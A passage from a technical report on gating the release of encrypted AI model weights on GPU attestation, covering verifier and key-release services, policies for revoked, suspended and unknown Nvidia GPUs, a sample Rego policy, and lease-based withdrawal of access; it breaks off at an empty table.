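Intel has a key-release service to go with the verifier. Intel's *Key Broker Service* (2024) explains that ordinary key managers such as HashiCorp Vault do not work directly with attestation services, so the broker connects them. In background-check mode, the broker requests a nonce from Intel Trust Authority, collects the machine's report and sends it for verification, optionally with a list of policies to apply. This lets the model owner's broker, not the customer's machine, choose the policies. The broker then checks the resulting claims against the policy for the requested key before releasing it.

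Intel wrote this description for its CPU technologies, though, and the broker's request contains a CPU report but no GPU evidence, so a model owner can't assume that the broker can check whether a GPU has been revoked. In passport mode, the VM could present a composite token that already includes the GPU claims, and the broker could require proof that a suitable Intel Trust Authority policy matched.

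### Trustee

Trustee is an open-source verifier and key-release service from the Confidential Containers project. Nvidia's *Attestation* describes Trustee's three parts: the Attestation Service checks evidence, the Reference Value Provider Service stores the known-good measurements, and the Key Broker Service releases or refuses keys. A model owner can run all three and so control both the verifier's report and the decision to refuse a key. The owner can also separate validating evidence from releasing secrets by using the passport mode described on the project's page *Key Broker Service (KBS)*.

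By default, however, Trustee uses Nvidia's NRAS to evaluate GPU evidence, according to Nvidia. Red Hat's *Discover*, part of the documentation for its version of Trustee, describes Trustee as a proxy. The VM sends its evidence to Trustee, which forwards the GPU part to NRAS, applies its own policy to the result and then releases or withholds the key. The VM itself needs no internet access.

Trustee's default policy denies keys to any client without valid evidence from a protected environment. This stops an ordinary server, but it is weaker than requiring a "good" certificate status for each of eight GPUs. Nvidia's template for recording a deployment, *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, includes a suggested release policy that covers the CPU's security level and the GPU's reference values, but not the status of the GPU's certificate. NRAS may still fail a revoked GPU, and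 the policy would then withhold the key, but a model owner that wants this result should include certificate status in the policy.

Trustee also has a local mode in which, according to Red Hat, the operator enters the expected GPU measurements by hand and the Attestation Service needs no connection to Nvidia's cloud. Without that connection, the service has no live source for revocation status, so it would probably pass a revoked GPU that runs approved firmware. Nvidia's own local verifier, by contrast, still uses Nvidia's OCSP service. A model owner might choose Trustee's local mode to depend less on Nvidia and lose the revocation check without noticing.

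Red Hat does not support the local mode in version 1.12 of its OpenShift sandboxed containers. It offers GPU attestation through NRAS only as a Technology Preview, which it does not recommend for production.

Two practical details could also weaken a checkpoint built on Trustee. First, a machine with many GPUs can produce a token too large for the web headers that carry it. Nvidia's fix is to turn off Trustee's verbose tokens, but the model owner should confirm that the shorter token still contains everything the owner's policy tests. Second, the set-up file for Trustee 0.21.0 downloads the latest program images, which may not be version 0.21.0. Unless the file is changed to use the exact identifiers Nvidia gives, a restart could replace the software that decides whether to release keys.

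### Attestation and key services in the cloud

If the model runs on a cloud provider's GPUs, the provider's own attestation service and key manager are the obvious candidates, but Google's cannot enforce revocation without help. Google's Confidential Space product runs approved software in a confidential VM and gives that software a token to present to relying parties. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists one claim about Nvidia GPUs, which states whether confidential computing is off, on or in a developer mode. The claim is still in preview, and Google notes that it covers only the GPU driver, not the whole device.

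The claim includes no certificate status or device identifier. A revoked H100 with confidential computing switched on would therefore produce the same claim as an unrevoked one. The token for Google's plain Confidential VMs has no GPU claims, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM token claims*.

According to Google Cloud, Google uses the passport model, and the relying parties include its own permission system (IAM) and a key manager run by the security company Thales. These relying parties can check only what the token contains, so a release rule could require that confidential computing be on but not that the certificate be in good standing.

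The model owner can fill the gap by running Nvidia's device attestation separately inside the VM and sending the result to its own key-release service, but this adds a source of false alarms. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that GPU attestation may fail because of a mismatch in measurement record 9, which Google and Nvidia are working to fix. The same record fails in Intel's sample token. A model owner that took every failed attestation as a sign of revocation would accuse honest customers.

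Microsoft's Azure currently pairs H100 GPUs with AMD CPUs in its confidential GPU machines, but a more detailed plan exists for Intel CPUs. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for attestation results that cover an Azure VM and its Nvidia GPUs. Employees of Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia wrote the draft, which expires in January 2027 unless they renew or replace it.

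Under the draft, the relying party is expected to release secrets only if every component passes, so one revoked GPU out of eight would block the key for the whole machine. The GPU results again come from Nvidia's verifier. The current NRAS format gives one status for a GPU's whole certificate chain, while the draft gives a separate status and revocation reason for each certificate. A model owner could therefore tell whether Nvidia had revoked this particular GPU or a certificate that many GPUs share.

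Several details make the draft risky to build on as it stands:

- The fields for the OCSP status and the revocation reason are optional, so a verifier could follow the format and leave them out.
- The definitions call the status field "ocsp_crl_status", but the sample result calls it "ocsp_status". A rule that looked for the word "revoked" under the wrong name would never find it.
- In the sample, the CPU has the favourable overall status "affirming" although its security level is "OutOfDate". A service that read only the overall status would miss this.
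- Kostal and colleagues assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. A large model spread across the eight GPUs in the example would break that assumption.

The sample result is also valid for eight hours, compared with five minutes for Intel's sample token. These are only examples, but if the customer's machine stores the token, a result from before a revocation can still unlock a key until the token expires.

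The key managers of the large clouds have no documented condition that tests Nvidia's GPU claims directly. Amazon's can tie a key to the measurements of a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's own kind of protected VM, but it has no equivalent for the revocation status of an Nvidia GPU. The model owner therefore needs a program that reads the GPU attestation result and requests the key from the key manager only if the result is acceptable. That program is the checkpoint, because if it has permission to fetch the key, the key manager will release the key even when the program skips the GPU check.

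### Where the key-release service can stand

The model owner has the most control if it runs the key-release service on its own servers. It can change the release policy without asking anyone, and it sees every refusal as it happens. But each customer site needs a working connection to the model owner whenever a server restarts, so an isolated data centre cannot use this arrangement. An outage at the model owner can also stop customers who have done nothing wrong.

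A specialist company can handle verification and key release. Fortanix sells a product that verifies the CPU report through services run by AMD, Intel or Microsoft and takes the GPU result from NRAS. It combines the two results into one certificate before releasing a key. In Nvidia's list of roles, such a company would be a delegate of the model owner. The model owner would set the policy under its contract, but the delegate's administrators run the system that applies it. They would also see refusals first, so the contract has to state which refusals they must report and how soon.

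Whoever holds the account with a cloud provider's key manager can normally change the release rules and read the logs. The key should sit in the model owner's account, because a customer who held it in their own account could edit the rule meant to restrain them. Even a careful model owner still depends on the provider, because the provider decides which claims its tokens contain.

The last option is to put the key manager on the customer's premises, as Nvidia does in its reference architecture for plain virtual machines. The model owner loads the keys and the release policy into it. This suits customers who want everything on site, but it gives the customer physical custody of the keys, even though the model owner wants to keep the customer away from the weights. The key manager would need tamper-resistant hardware, such as a hardware security module, and the customer must not have the administrator's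 password.

Even then, the customer controls the network and could block new revocation data from reaching the verifier. If the verifier requires a fresh status, this only locks the customer out, but a verifier that accepts stored answers might keep passing a revoked GPU until those answers expire. Red Hat advises running Trustee in a trusted environment, on a separate cluster from the workload. If the model owner doesn't trust the customer, a second cluster in the customer's building would not be enough.

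Nvidia's documents are less clear about who runs an on-site service. The list of roles assigns the job to the model owner or its delegate, but *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* names the platform provider and the "key-release authority" as owners of the key-release services. The model owner still keeps some control under the architecture. It controls the retirement of old keys, according to *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, and *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the model owner disables a key and the service must then fail to start. The parties would have to settle in their contract who may edit the policy.

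In Nvidia's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, error records go to the platform operator, its security monitoring system and its security team, but not to the model owner. In the example, the recipients all belong to the customer. For each key decision, Nvidia requires a record of the key, the request and the policy version, but not of the GPU. The model owner might therefore never learn that a checkpoint had refused a revoked chip, or might learn of the refusal but not which of the eight GPUs caused it. It should ask for its own copy of the records, including the device identifiers.

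### Who decides, reports and refuses in each set-up

| Set-up | Who decides the status | Who reports it | Who refuses the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRAS with the model owner's own key-release service | Nvidia | Nvidia, through NRAS | Model owner |
| Nvidia's local verifier, run by the model owner | Nvidia | Model owner, from Nvidia's OCSP data | Model owner |
| Intel Trust Authority | Nvidia | Nvidia through NRAS, with Intel passing on the result | Whoever runs the key-release service |
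| Trustee with its default verifier, run by the model owner | Nvidia | Nvidia through NRAS, with Trustee passing on the result | Model owner, if its policy tests the status |
| Trustee in local mode | Nvidia | Nobody | Nobody |
| Fortanix | Nvidia | Nvidia through NRAS, with Fortanix passing on the result | Fortanix, under the model owner's policy |
| Google's token and key services alone | Nvidia | Nobody | Nobody |
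| Key manager on the customer's premises | Nvidia | The verifier, from live or stored OCSP data | The on-site service, under the policy the model owner loaded |

"Nobody" in the last column means that nobody refuses the key because of revocation, though the service may still refuse it for another reason, such as the GPU having confidential computing turned off. A model owner can fix both set-ups by requiring a separate result from NRAS or from a verifier that queries Nvidia's OCSP service.

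A verifier can also refuse a key in effect, as well as report a result. This happens if Intel withholds a token because a policy failed, or if NRAS returns an error in place of claims. It works only if the key-release service won't release a key without a result.

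## Writing a release policy for revoked, suspended and unknown devices

When the key-release service checks the status of a GPU's certificate, the result may be good, revoked, suspended or unknown, or there may be no response. The model owner has to decide in advance what the service does in each case, because nobody reviews a request before the service releases the key.

A model owner that uses Nvidia's SDK can set these rules in two places. The first is the evidence policy, which controls how strictly the verifier checks a GPU. Nvidia supplies a default, and the policy's settings mostly loosen Nvidia's checks. To add a condition of its own, such as a list of permitted GPUs, the owner needs to write a relying party policy, which is optional and tests the claims that the verifier produces. According to Nvidia's *Configuring attestation*, the owner writes this policy in Rego, a language for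 rules that evaluate to true or false, and the SDK treats the attestation as failed unless the owner's rule is true.

### Revoked GPUs

The default evidence policy requires the status "good", so the SDK fails a revoked GPU even if the model owner writes no revocation rule. Nvidia documents settings for certificate holds, nonces and claim versions, but none for ignoring a permanent revocation. An owner that wanted to release keys to a revoked GPU would have to make its key-release service disregard the SDK's result.

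A model owner might sometimes want to release a key to a revoked device. If Nvidia revoked a shared certificate by mistake, healthy GPUs at many customers would fail attestation at their next restart. An honest customer whose chip Nvidia revoked because of a compromise may also have urgent work that needs the model.

But a compromised chip is more dangerous to the weights than a diverted one. Someone who has extracted the chip's private key can write a program that signs reports as that GPU, with whatever measurements the policy requires. A hostile administrator could present that program to the confidential VM as a GPU, and the VM might send it the weights. A diverted chip with an intact key still protects the weights from its holder. Since revocation status alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, an owner that makes exceptions for revoked GPUs risks releasing the weights to such a program.

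A wrongly refused key is also easier to correct than a wrongly released one. The owner can release a refused key an hour later, but cannot get the weights back if they leak after a wrongful release. Both points are reasons to refuse every revoked GPU.

If a shared certificate is revoked by mistake, the owner should first confirm the mistake with Nvidia. It could then write a temporary exception that names the affected GPUs by device identifier and expires after a few days. This is narrower than switching off the revocation check, which would also admit every GPU that Nvidia had revoked for good reason.

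### Suspended GPUs

A certificate on hold counts as revoked until the authority lifts the hold, according to Red Hat's *Chapter 6. Revoking certificates and issuing CRLs*. The default evidence policy therefore refuses it. Nvidia keeps the reference values for early-access software on hold, and one setting relaxes the policy for people who test that software.

The setting's effect on a GPU's own certificate remains unclear. In Nvidia's older Python tools, the setting applies only to reference values, according to Nvidia's *Usage*. The Python SDK has an environment variable with the same limit, and its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists the variable as off by default. Nvidia has since replaced these tools with a C++ SDK, for which it states no such limit.

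The model owner can avoid depending on the answer. Version 3 of the claims gives the GPU's own certificate chain a separate status, and a Rego rule that requires this status to be "good" will refuse a suspended GPU even if the verifier accepts holds on software.

A rule that looks for the hold itself would be riskier. Nvidia spells the reason as "CERT_HOLD", "CERTIFICATE_HOLD" and "certificate_hold" in its pages, and its sample results include no revoked certificate to show which spelling the claims use. Intel notes that text comparisons in these policies are case-sensitive, so a rule with the wrong spelling would never find a hold. Nvidia also fills a warning field in the claims when a certificate is on hold, but the description does not specify whether the certificate belongs to the chip or its software. The field is therefore useful in a log but too vague to use for deciding whether to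 release a key.

Refusal is also the better rule for a GPU on hold. Nvidia could place a hold while it investigates a report of diversion, and a policy that accepted GPUs on hold would let whoever has the chip load the model during the investigation. If Nvidia lifts the hold, the server can request the key again. An honest customer may lose days of service in the meantime, so the model owner should tell the customer which GPU is on hold and help it ask Nvidia why.

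If the verifier runs inside the customer's VM, the model owner should confirm that the VM's measurements or launch policy cover the environment variable as well as the program's files. Someone who starts a program can often set its environment variables without changing its files, so a measurement of the files alone would not detect this.

### Four meanings of "unknown device"

An operator who sees "unknown device" in a log could be looking at any of four problems:

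| Meaning | Likely cause | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| The OCSP service answers "unknown" | The query went to the wrong responder, or Nvidia's records are incomplete | Refuse, check the responder's address and ask Nvidia |
| The certificate does not chain to Nvidia's root | A forgery, another maker's device or a broken verifier | Refuse; repair the verifier if every GPU fails |
| The verifier does not support the GPU's architecture | Old verifier software or an unsuitable GPU | Refuse until a verifier can check the GPU |
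| The GPU is genuine but not on the model owner's list | A repair, an unreported purchase or a diverted chip | Refuse and compare the identifier with the customer's records |

The default evidence policy accepts only an OCSP answer of "good", so it refuses "unknown". An "unknown" answer would be odd for a certificate that Nvidia issued. Nvidia's *Command Reference* shows that users can change the responder's address in Nvidia's tools, so a configuration error could be the cause. Nvidia's records may also be missing an entry, in which case a retry may succeed once Nvidia adds it. Neither possibility is a reason to release the key in the meantime.

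A certificate that doesn't lead to Nvidia's root provides no evidence that the device is an Nvidia GPU, so there is no reason to grant an exception. But a fault in the verifier can also cause this failure. According to Nvidia, a local verifier may have lost its root certificate file, and reinstalling the SDK may fix the problem. If the file is lost, all eight GPUs in the example would fail together.

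A verifier's lack of support for an architecture is not evidence against the chip. Nvidia's description of the version 3 claims still defines the architecture check as a test for Ampere or Hopper, its two older generations. But Nvidia added Blackwell support to NRAS in January 2025, and a sample token from Intel shows two Blackwell GPUs passing this check, so the description is evidently out of date. A model owner that copied it into a policy would refuse the newer chips for no reason.

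Unsupported hardware can also block supported hardware in the same machine. Intel's C-language client returns an error if any Nvidia GPU on the system has an unsupported architecture. A customer that added an old graphics card to the eight-GPU server and made it visible to the VM could lose access to the model even though nothing was wrong with the eight H100s.

A genuine GPU that is not on the model owner's list passes all of Nvidia's checks, so the model owner needs its own rule to refuse it.

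### Refusing listed chips or admitting only listed chips

The model owner can write the rule to serve every healthy GPU except those on a refusal list, or to serve only the GPUs on an admission list. Both lists use the device identifier, which Nvidia calls the ueid. In Intel's sample token it is a 48-digit number, different for each GPU. The internet standard that defines the ueid requires it to stay the same for the life of the device.

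A refusal list usually takes little work and does not inconvenience honest customers. It suits a model owner whose customers rent GPUs from large clouds, where a VM may start on any of thousands of machines. It also lets the owner act before Nvidia does, for instance after a distributor reports a stolen shipment.

To add a chip to the refusal list, though, the owner has to know that it was diverted and what its ueid is. Sales and shipping records more often contain the serial number of a board or server. Nvidia's description of the claims does not include a way to derive one number from the other, so the owner may need Nvidia or the server's maker to match them. Until someone matches them, a diverted chip that Nvidia hasn't revoked passes both Nvidia's check and the owner's.

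An admission list, which names the GPUs that the model owner has agreed to serve, would keep out a diverted chip even if nobody knew it had been diverted. Suppose a smuggler sells an H100 to a company that has obtained the encrypted weights. The chip's certificate is valid and its identifier is on no refusal list. The key-release service would still refuse it because it is not on the admission list.

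This advantage depends on how the owner compiles the list. The easiest way is to attest the customer's machines at installation and copy the identifiers from the result. But if one of those machines already contains a diverted chip, the owner will enrol that chip too. The owner should therefore check the identifiers against the seller's purchase records, which brings back the problem of matching serial numbers. A server maker that recorded each GPU's ueid before shipping could solve this for both kinds of list.

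Repairs create most of the later work. If a technician replaces a GPU, the new one has a new identifier, and the server cannot load the model until the owner adds that identifier. A repair that keeps the same chip shouldn't change the identifier. A site that replaced 50 of its 1,000 GPUs a year would send the owner about one update a week. If a broken GPU stopped the customer's service, the customer would want an answer within minutes. It could register its spare GPUs in advance to avoid the wait.

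The owner also has to remove identifiers from the list. If a customer sells an admitted GPU, the chip keeps its identifier and its good status, so the buyer could use its place on the list. A separate list for each customer limits this risk, because the chip would then be accepted only for requests made in the original customer's name. The list still cannot show whether the customer has moved the machine to another country, because the claims contain no location.

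Older records may use the wrong identifier. Version 1 of Nvidia's claims included a second identifier, the GPU's UUID, which versions 2 and 3 do not list. A list of UUIDs would therefore match nothing in a version 3 result. The service would refuse every GPU if it used the list for admission, and none if it used the list for refusal.

An admission list is worth the upkeep for a small number of known sites, such as the customer's in the example. The owner should still check revocation, because a chip may still be on the list when Nvidia learns that it has been stolen or compromised.

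### When no answer arrives

A service fails closed if it withholds the key when it cannot get a revocation status, and fails open if it releases the key anyway. Nvidia's verifier tools fail closed, but a developer could program the key-release service to treat an aborted verification as an outage and release the key.

Some products offer that choice as a setting. Micro Focus' *Validate Cert Using OCSP*, a guide to access settings in network-management software, lists an ATTEMPT mode that checks OCSP but allows access if the service is unavailable, and a REQUIRE mode that makes the check compulsory.

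The argument for failing open is that Nvidia would otherwise become a single point of failure for every model owner that uses the checkpoint. If its OCSP service went down for a day, a hospital whose server restarted that morning could not run its model, even though nobody suspected a problem with its GPUs. Almost all the GPUs that need a key during an outage will probably be in good standing, and a model owner that sells a reliable service may find it hard to justify refusing them keys.

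The argument against failing open is that the holder of a revoked chip may be able to cause the outage. If the verifier runs inside the customer's VM, the status query crosses the customer's network, and the customer can block it with a firewall rule. The revocation check would then be useless against the customer it is meant to catch.

The customer has less influence if the verifier is NRAS or runs on the model owner's servers, because the query then doesn't cross the customer's network. To exploit a service that fails open, the customer would have to wait for a real outage or attack Nvidia's OCSP service. That is harder, but a patient customer with a revoked chip has to succeed only once, because a single release gives the VM the key.

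As a compromise, the service can make a live query first and fall back on a stored answer if the query fails. The stored answer must be "good", for the same GPU, and recent enough. Nvidia's SDK can store answers for this purpose if the verifier skips the nonce check.

Suppose the owner allows stored answers up to 24 hours old, which matches the lifetime in Nvidia's sample response. The service stores a good answer for a GPU at 8:00 on Monday, an outage begins at 8:30, and Nvidia revokes the GPU at 9:00. The GPU could still get a key until 8:00 on Tuesday, after which the service would refuse it. A customer could not extend that deadline by deliberately blocking the query.

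The compromise works only if recent answers exist. A server that has run for three months last requested a key three months ago, so the answer stored then would be too old to use. But an OCSP query needs only the certificate, not the GPU, so the model owner can store the certificate of each GPU on its admission list and query its status on a schedule. Checking 1,000 GPUs every six hours takes 4,000 queries a day for the device certificates, plus a few for the certificates they share.

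For valuable weights, a reasonable default is to fail closed but accept a stored revocation status up to a day old. An owner that cannot tolerate a day's delay in enforcing a revocation should require a live answer every time and warn its customers that an outage at Nvidia may prevent a restart.

### What happened with web browsers

Browser makers faced the same choice on a much larger scale. A browser opening a secure page could use OCSP to check with the site's certificate authority whether the certificate was still good. The authorities' servers were sometimes slow or unreachable, and the login pages of hotel and airport networks often blocked the query. Most browsers therefore loaded the page if they received no answer.

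This left a gap for attackers, because someone who has stolen a website's private key must intercept a visitor's connection to use it, and from that position can usually block the OCSP query too. Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, compared the check in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Google removed the routine online check from Chrome that year and began sending browsers a list of selected revoked certificates instead. Mozilla later developed a compressed record of revoked certificates that Firefox downloads and checks on the user's computer.

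Some certificate authorities have since abandoned OCSP. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates to hundreds of millions of websites, shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Let's Encrypt objected mainly on privacy grounds, because each query revealed to the authority which website somebody at a particular internet address was visiting. It now publishes lists of revoked certificates.

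The browsers' experience is a good argument against failing open when the customer controls the network, because an attacker who can block the query defeats the check, just as with a browser. It is a weaker argument against failing closed. A browser that refused pages during an outage would have stopped millions of people from reading ordinary websites, and they could have switched to a more permissive browser. A key-release service handles far fewer requests, mostly when servers start, and deals with one certificate authority under a contract. During an outage, it can retry for ten minutes or telephone the customer, who cannot get the key anywhere else.

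Let's Encrypt's decision to close its OCSP service also points to a long-term risk. Its standard certificates lasted 90 days, so one that escaped revocation soon expired anyway, but Nvidia's device certificates effectively never expire. If Nvidia closed its own OCSP service in 2035 without a replacement, a policy that failed closed would reject every GPU, and one that failed open would accept revoked GPUs indefinitely.

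A downloadable revocation list, like those browsers now use, would reduce dependence on a live service. A model owner could store it, check it during an outage and avoid telling Nvidia which GPUs are requesting keys. The owner would still need regular updates, and someone who blocked them could keep an old list in use.

### A policy for the eight-GPU server

The following Rego policy applies these choices to the example server. It uses the format of Intel Trust Authority, whose documentation lists the device identifier among the claims a policy can test. The names beginning with "ueid" are placeholders for the eight real identifiers.

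```rego
import rego.v1

default match := false

admitted := {
    "ueid-0", "ueid-1", "ueid-2", "ueid-3",
    "ueid-4", "ueid-5", "ueid-6", "ueid-7"
}

match if {
    input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-overall-att-result"] == true

    ids := {id |
        some key in object.keys(input.nvgpu.claim_details)
        id := input.nvgpu.claim_details[key].ueid
    }
    count(ids) == 8

    every key in object.keys(input.nvgpu.claim_details) {
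        gpu := input.nvgpu.claim_details[key]
        chain := gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain"]
        gpu.ueid in admitted
        chain["x-nvidia-cert-status"] == "valid"
        chain["x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status"] == "good"
    }
}
```

The policy denies by default, because `match` is false unless every condition in the block below it holds. The first condition requires Nvidia's overall result to be true, which covers measurements and signatures. The next part collects the device identifiers and requires eight different ones. The final part requires each GPU to be on the admission list, have a valid certificate chain and have the OCSP status "good". A complete policy would also test the measurements of the confidential VM.

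The count guards against an empty list of claims, which is easy to overlook. In Rego, a condition on "every" item in an empty list is true, so if NRAS returned an error with no claims, the final part, taken alone, would be satisfied. The overall result would probably catch this, but the count works however NRAS reports errors. Counting distinct identifiers instead of entries also prevents a customer from passing by submitting evidence from one healthy GPU eight times.

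The comparison with "good" also matters because Rego treats any text standing alone as true, even the word "revoked". A sample policy in Nvidia's *Configuring attestation* contains this mistake. The line meant to confirm that the measurements match names the measurement result without comparing it with "success", so a result of "fail" would satisfy it. An older sample from Intel would reject a healthy GPU because it requires the GPU's measurements not to match, while also requiring a count of zero mismatches. Intel warns that its samples are only illustrations.

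A model owner that uses Nvidia's SDK directly can keep the same tests but has to change their form, because the SDK expects a rule called `nv_match` in a package called `policy` and supplies the devices as a plain list that may include NVSwitch chips. The sample GPU claims on Nvidia's page omit the ueid, although the full description of version 3 includes it. The owner should first check that a real result contains the ueid, because the policy would otherwise refuse every GPU. The older Python verifier poses a similar risk because it produces version 2 claims by default, and those lack the separate OCSP status.

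Here is how Intel's version of the policy responds in four situations:

| Situation | What the policy receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All eight GPUs are good and listed | Eight sets of claims that pass | Match; the service may release the key |
| Nvidia has revoked one GPU | A "revoked" status, or no claims for that GPU | No match; no key |
| One GPU is not on the list | Eight good statuses, but one unfamiliar identifier | No match; no key |
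| The OCSP service is down | Claims without a good status, or no token to test | No match, or the policy never runs |

One revoked GPU therefore blocks the whole server. If the customer removed it and tried again with seven, the server would still fail the GPU count check, which is meant to make the customer explain the change. The owner can then add a replacement GPU's identifier or approve a policy for seven GPUs if the model fits in their memory.

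For the unlisted GPU, Nvidia's result shows nothing wrong, so the owner has to investigate on its own. The customer may have replaced a faulty GPU and forgotten to report it. In that case, the seller's records should show the purchase, and the owner can add the new identifier. If the customer cannot explain where the GPU came from, the owner has found a possible diversion that revocation would have missed.

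Each such change alters the policy's hash, so a key-release service that checks the hash also needs the new one. Intel also limits an account to ten policies per subscription and lets the account's administrators read the text of those policies. An owner with many customers would do better to keep the admission lists in its own key-release service and use Intel's policy only for the status checks.

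An outage is the one case that the Rego policy may not be able to handle, because if Intel issues no token, the policy has nothing to evaluate. The outcome then depends on the key-release service's code, which should refuse any request without a token that lists this policy as matched. An owner that wants to accept stored OCSP responses during an outage needs a local verifier as a fallback, since those responses can replace the live status check but not the check of the GPU's report.

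## Withdrawing access from a chip revoked after it has the key

Suppose all eight GPUs in a server pass the release policy and Nvidia revokes one of them an hour later. The confidential VM already has the key and has copied the decrypted weights into GPU memory. Nvidia's OCSP service now returns a revoked status for that GPU, but nothing on the server reacts to the change, so the model keeps answering requests.

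The attestation result can't show a later revocation either. Kostal and colleagues state in their draft format that a result reflects a machine's security only when the evidence is collected, and that accounting for later changes requires full re-attestation. They also assume that the GPUs in a VM stay the same after it starts, so the platform must stop anyone from plugging in another. That rule doesn't cover a GPU that stays in place while Nvidia revokes its certificate.

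Confidential computing makes withdrawal harder because it keeps both the customer and the model owner out of the VM, so the owner can't log in and delete the weights. The customer can shut the VM down, but a customer who knows that the chip is revoked has a strong incentive to leave the VM running.

Nvidia's twelve-step flow ends when the model starts accepting traffic, with no later check. Nvidia does provide for "emergency disablement", which stops further key releases.

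Nvidia's acceptance test only requires a disabled key to prevent the model from starting. A server already running the model would keep running it until a crash, power cut or driver update forced a restart, which might not happen for months.

### Leasing the key

To stop a running model, the owner needs software inside the VM that can shut it down. One method is a lease, in which the key-release service grants the key for a fixed time, such as an hour, and the program serving the model must stop when that time ends unless it receives a renewal.

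The serving program has to enforce the time limit, because the key would still decrypt the weights years later. It does this by refusing requests and overwriting both the key and the weights in CPU and GPU memory. Nvidia's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* also allows decrypted weights to be kept in encrypted storage inside the VM if the policy permits it, so the program must erase any copy there too.

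The owner can require a lease timer because, in Nvidia's architecture, it builds the software image that contains the serving program and the code that loads the model. It can put the timer in that image and release the key only to an image with the right measurement. A customer who removed the timer would change the measurement and get no key. Under Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the operator can restart or replace the workload in an emergency, but a repair that changes a measured component also blocks the release of production keys until someone has reviewed and registered the new measurement.

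The timer also depends on software outside the image. The platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software control the VM's operating system, and a modified operating system could freeze the timer, so the owner has to check the operating system's measurements as well. A VM also often takes the time from its host, which the customer runs. The program should instead measure the lease with the VM's hardware time counter, which Intel TDX protects from the host. Newer AMD processors offer a similar feature.

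The program must stop if it receives no messages, because a customer could use a firewall rule to block an order to stop. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that keeps adapters, small sets of extra weights that hold one company's expertise, in a protected VM on the CPU while the main model runs on an ordinary GPU. The adapter's owner can give each client a lease that expires automatically at a set time or after a set number of requests, and can also cancel it early with a signed message.

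To withdraw an adapter completely, the owner sends a signed request to the protected VM. An erasure routine in the measured image overwrites the adapter, and the VM returns a final attestation report with a revocation marker. If the marker is missing, the owner knows the erasure may have failed. The owner can't force the erasure, because the request travels through a host that the owner doesn't trust. If that host is hostile, the owner can rely only on the lease expiring.

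Cai and colleagues ran the prototype with models of about a billion parameters on RTX 3090 GPUs, which don't support confidential computing. Their test is therefore evidence that leases and measured erasure can work for small adapters, but not that they work for a large model spread across eight H100s.

### Renewing the lease through re-attestation

A lease catches a revoked chip only if the service checks the chip again before renewing. With full re-attestation, a renewal would work as follows:

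1. The serving program requests a renewal before the lease ends and receives a new nonce.
2. The attestation agent in the VM collects new evidence from the CPU and all eight GPUs.
3. The verifier checks the evidence and the current status of each GPU's certificate.
4. The key-release service applies the release policy and sends a signed renewal or a refusal.
5. If no renewal arrives, the serving program stops when the lease ends.

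Withdrawing access depends on both the attestation agent and the serving program, so the owner must measure both. As with the first key release, one revoked GPU blocks access for all eight.

Checking only for revocation takes less work than a full attestation. If the key-release service kept the GPUs' certificates from the first attestation, it can query their status without new evidence from the VM. This check would miss a firmware change, so an owner might run it every hour and repeat the full attestation once a day.

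In *C8s*, Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) describe a system for Kubernetes clusters that uses expiry differently. A service inside the cluster issues each workload a certificate for communicating with the others. The certificate lasts for hours, and the workload must attest again to renew it. If renewal fails, the workload loses access to the cluster's encrypted network when the certificate expires. Asad and colleagues see it as an advantage that there is "no separate revocation channel to operate or to fail".

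C8s cuts a model off from its users but leaves the weights in memory. It would stop a revoked chip only if the measured software refused traffic arriving by any other route. The cluster's operator approves the list of permitted software, and in the eight-GPU example the operator is the customer, so the model owner would have to control that list or check it independently.

Asad and colleagues name outdated firmware and withdrawn software measurements as reasons to refuse renewal, but not a revoked GPU certificate. Their certificate service already verifies GPU evidence, so a developer could add a check for revoked certificates. C8s also lets users reject a server whose attestation is more than a few minutes old. This protects users from a compromised server, but a customer with a revoked chip is the user and can skip the check.

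### Expiring tokens and new keys

A short-lived attestation token limits how long a customer can wait between passing attestation and requesting the key. The sample token in Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) lasts 300 seconds. The key-release service checks the expiry time, so the check doesn't depend on software in the VM. But once the service has released the key, the token's expiry has no effect on the model.

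The owner can also encrypt the weights with a new key and retire the old one. A revoked chip could not then load the next version of the model or restart the old one. But the copy already in its memory would keep running unless the measured serving program had what amounts to a lease, requiring it to fetch the new key by a deadline or erase the old weights.

Disabling a key that many customers share would also block healthy servers at their next restart, so the owner should give each customer a separate key. The owner can still encrypt the large weight files only once, with a common data key, and then encrypt that small data key with each customer's key.

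### What a model owner can use today

Nvidia's reference architecture has no ready-made lease, Intel's tokens apply only before the key is released, and C8s does not list GPU revocation as a reason for refusal. A model owner who wants to withdraw a whole model from a revoked GPU has to add something to these products.

The simplest addition is a maximum running time. The measured serving program shuts the VM down after 24 hours, and Kubernetes starts a new one, which has to pass attestation and request the key again. The program must shut down the whole VM because another program inside it handled the key and may still have a copy. The drawback is that service stops each day while the server reloads the weights. An owner with several servers at a site can restart them at different times.

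Renewing without a restart takes more work. Trustee lets a running workload request secrets directly, so the serving program could request a small secret every hour and treat its arrival as the renewal. The owner would have to confirm that each request triggers a new attestation and a live status check, because a service that accepted an earlier token would renew the lease of a revoked chip.

### How long a revoked chip can keep running

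The longest a model can run after its chip is revoked is the maximum age of revocation status that the verifier accepts, plus the life of the token and the length of the lease. If the verifier accepts a status up to 24 hours old, the token lasts 5 minutes and the lease lasts one hour, the total is 25 hours and 5 minutes.

Suppose the OCSP service signs a "good" answer just before 9:00 on Monday, and Nvidia revokes the GPU at 9:00. The verifier keeps using the stored answer, so the hourly renewals continue. Just before 9:00 on Tuesday, the verifier accepts that answer for the last time and issues a token. The customer's VM presents the token at 9:05 and receives a final one-hour lease, which ends at 10:05 on Tuesday.

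| Arrangement | Oldest accepted status | Token life | Lease | Longest run after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
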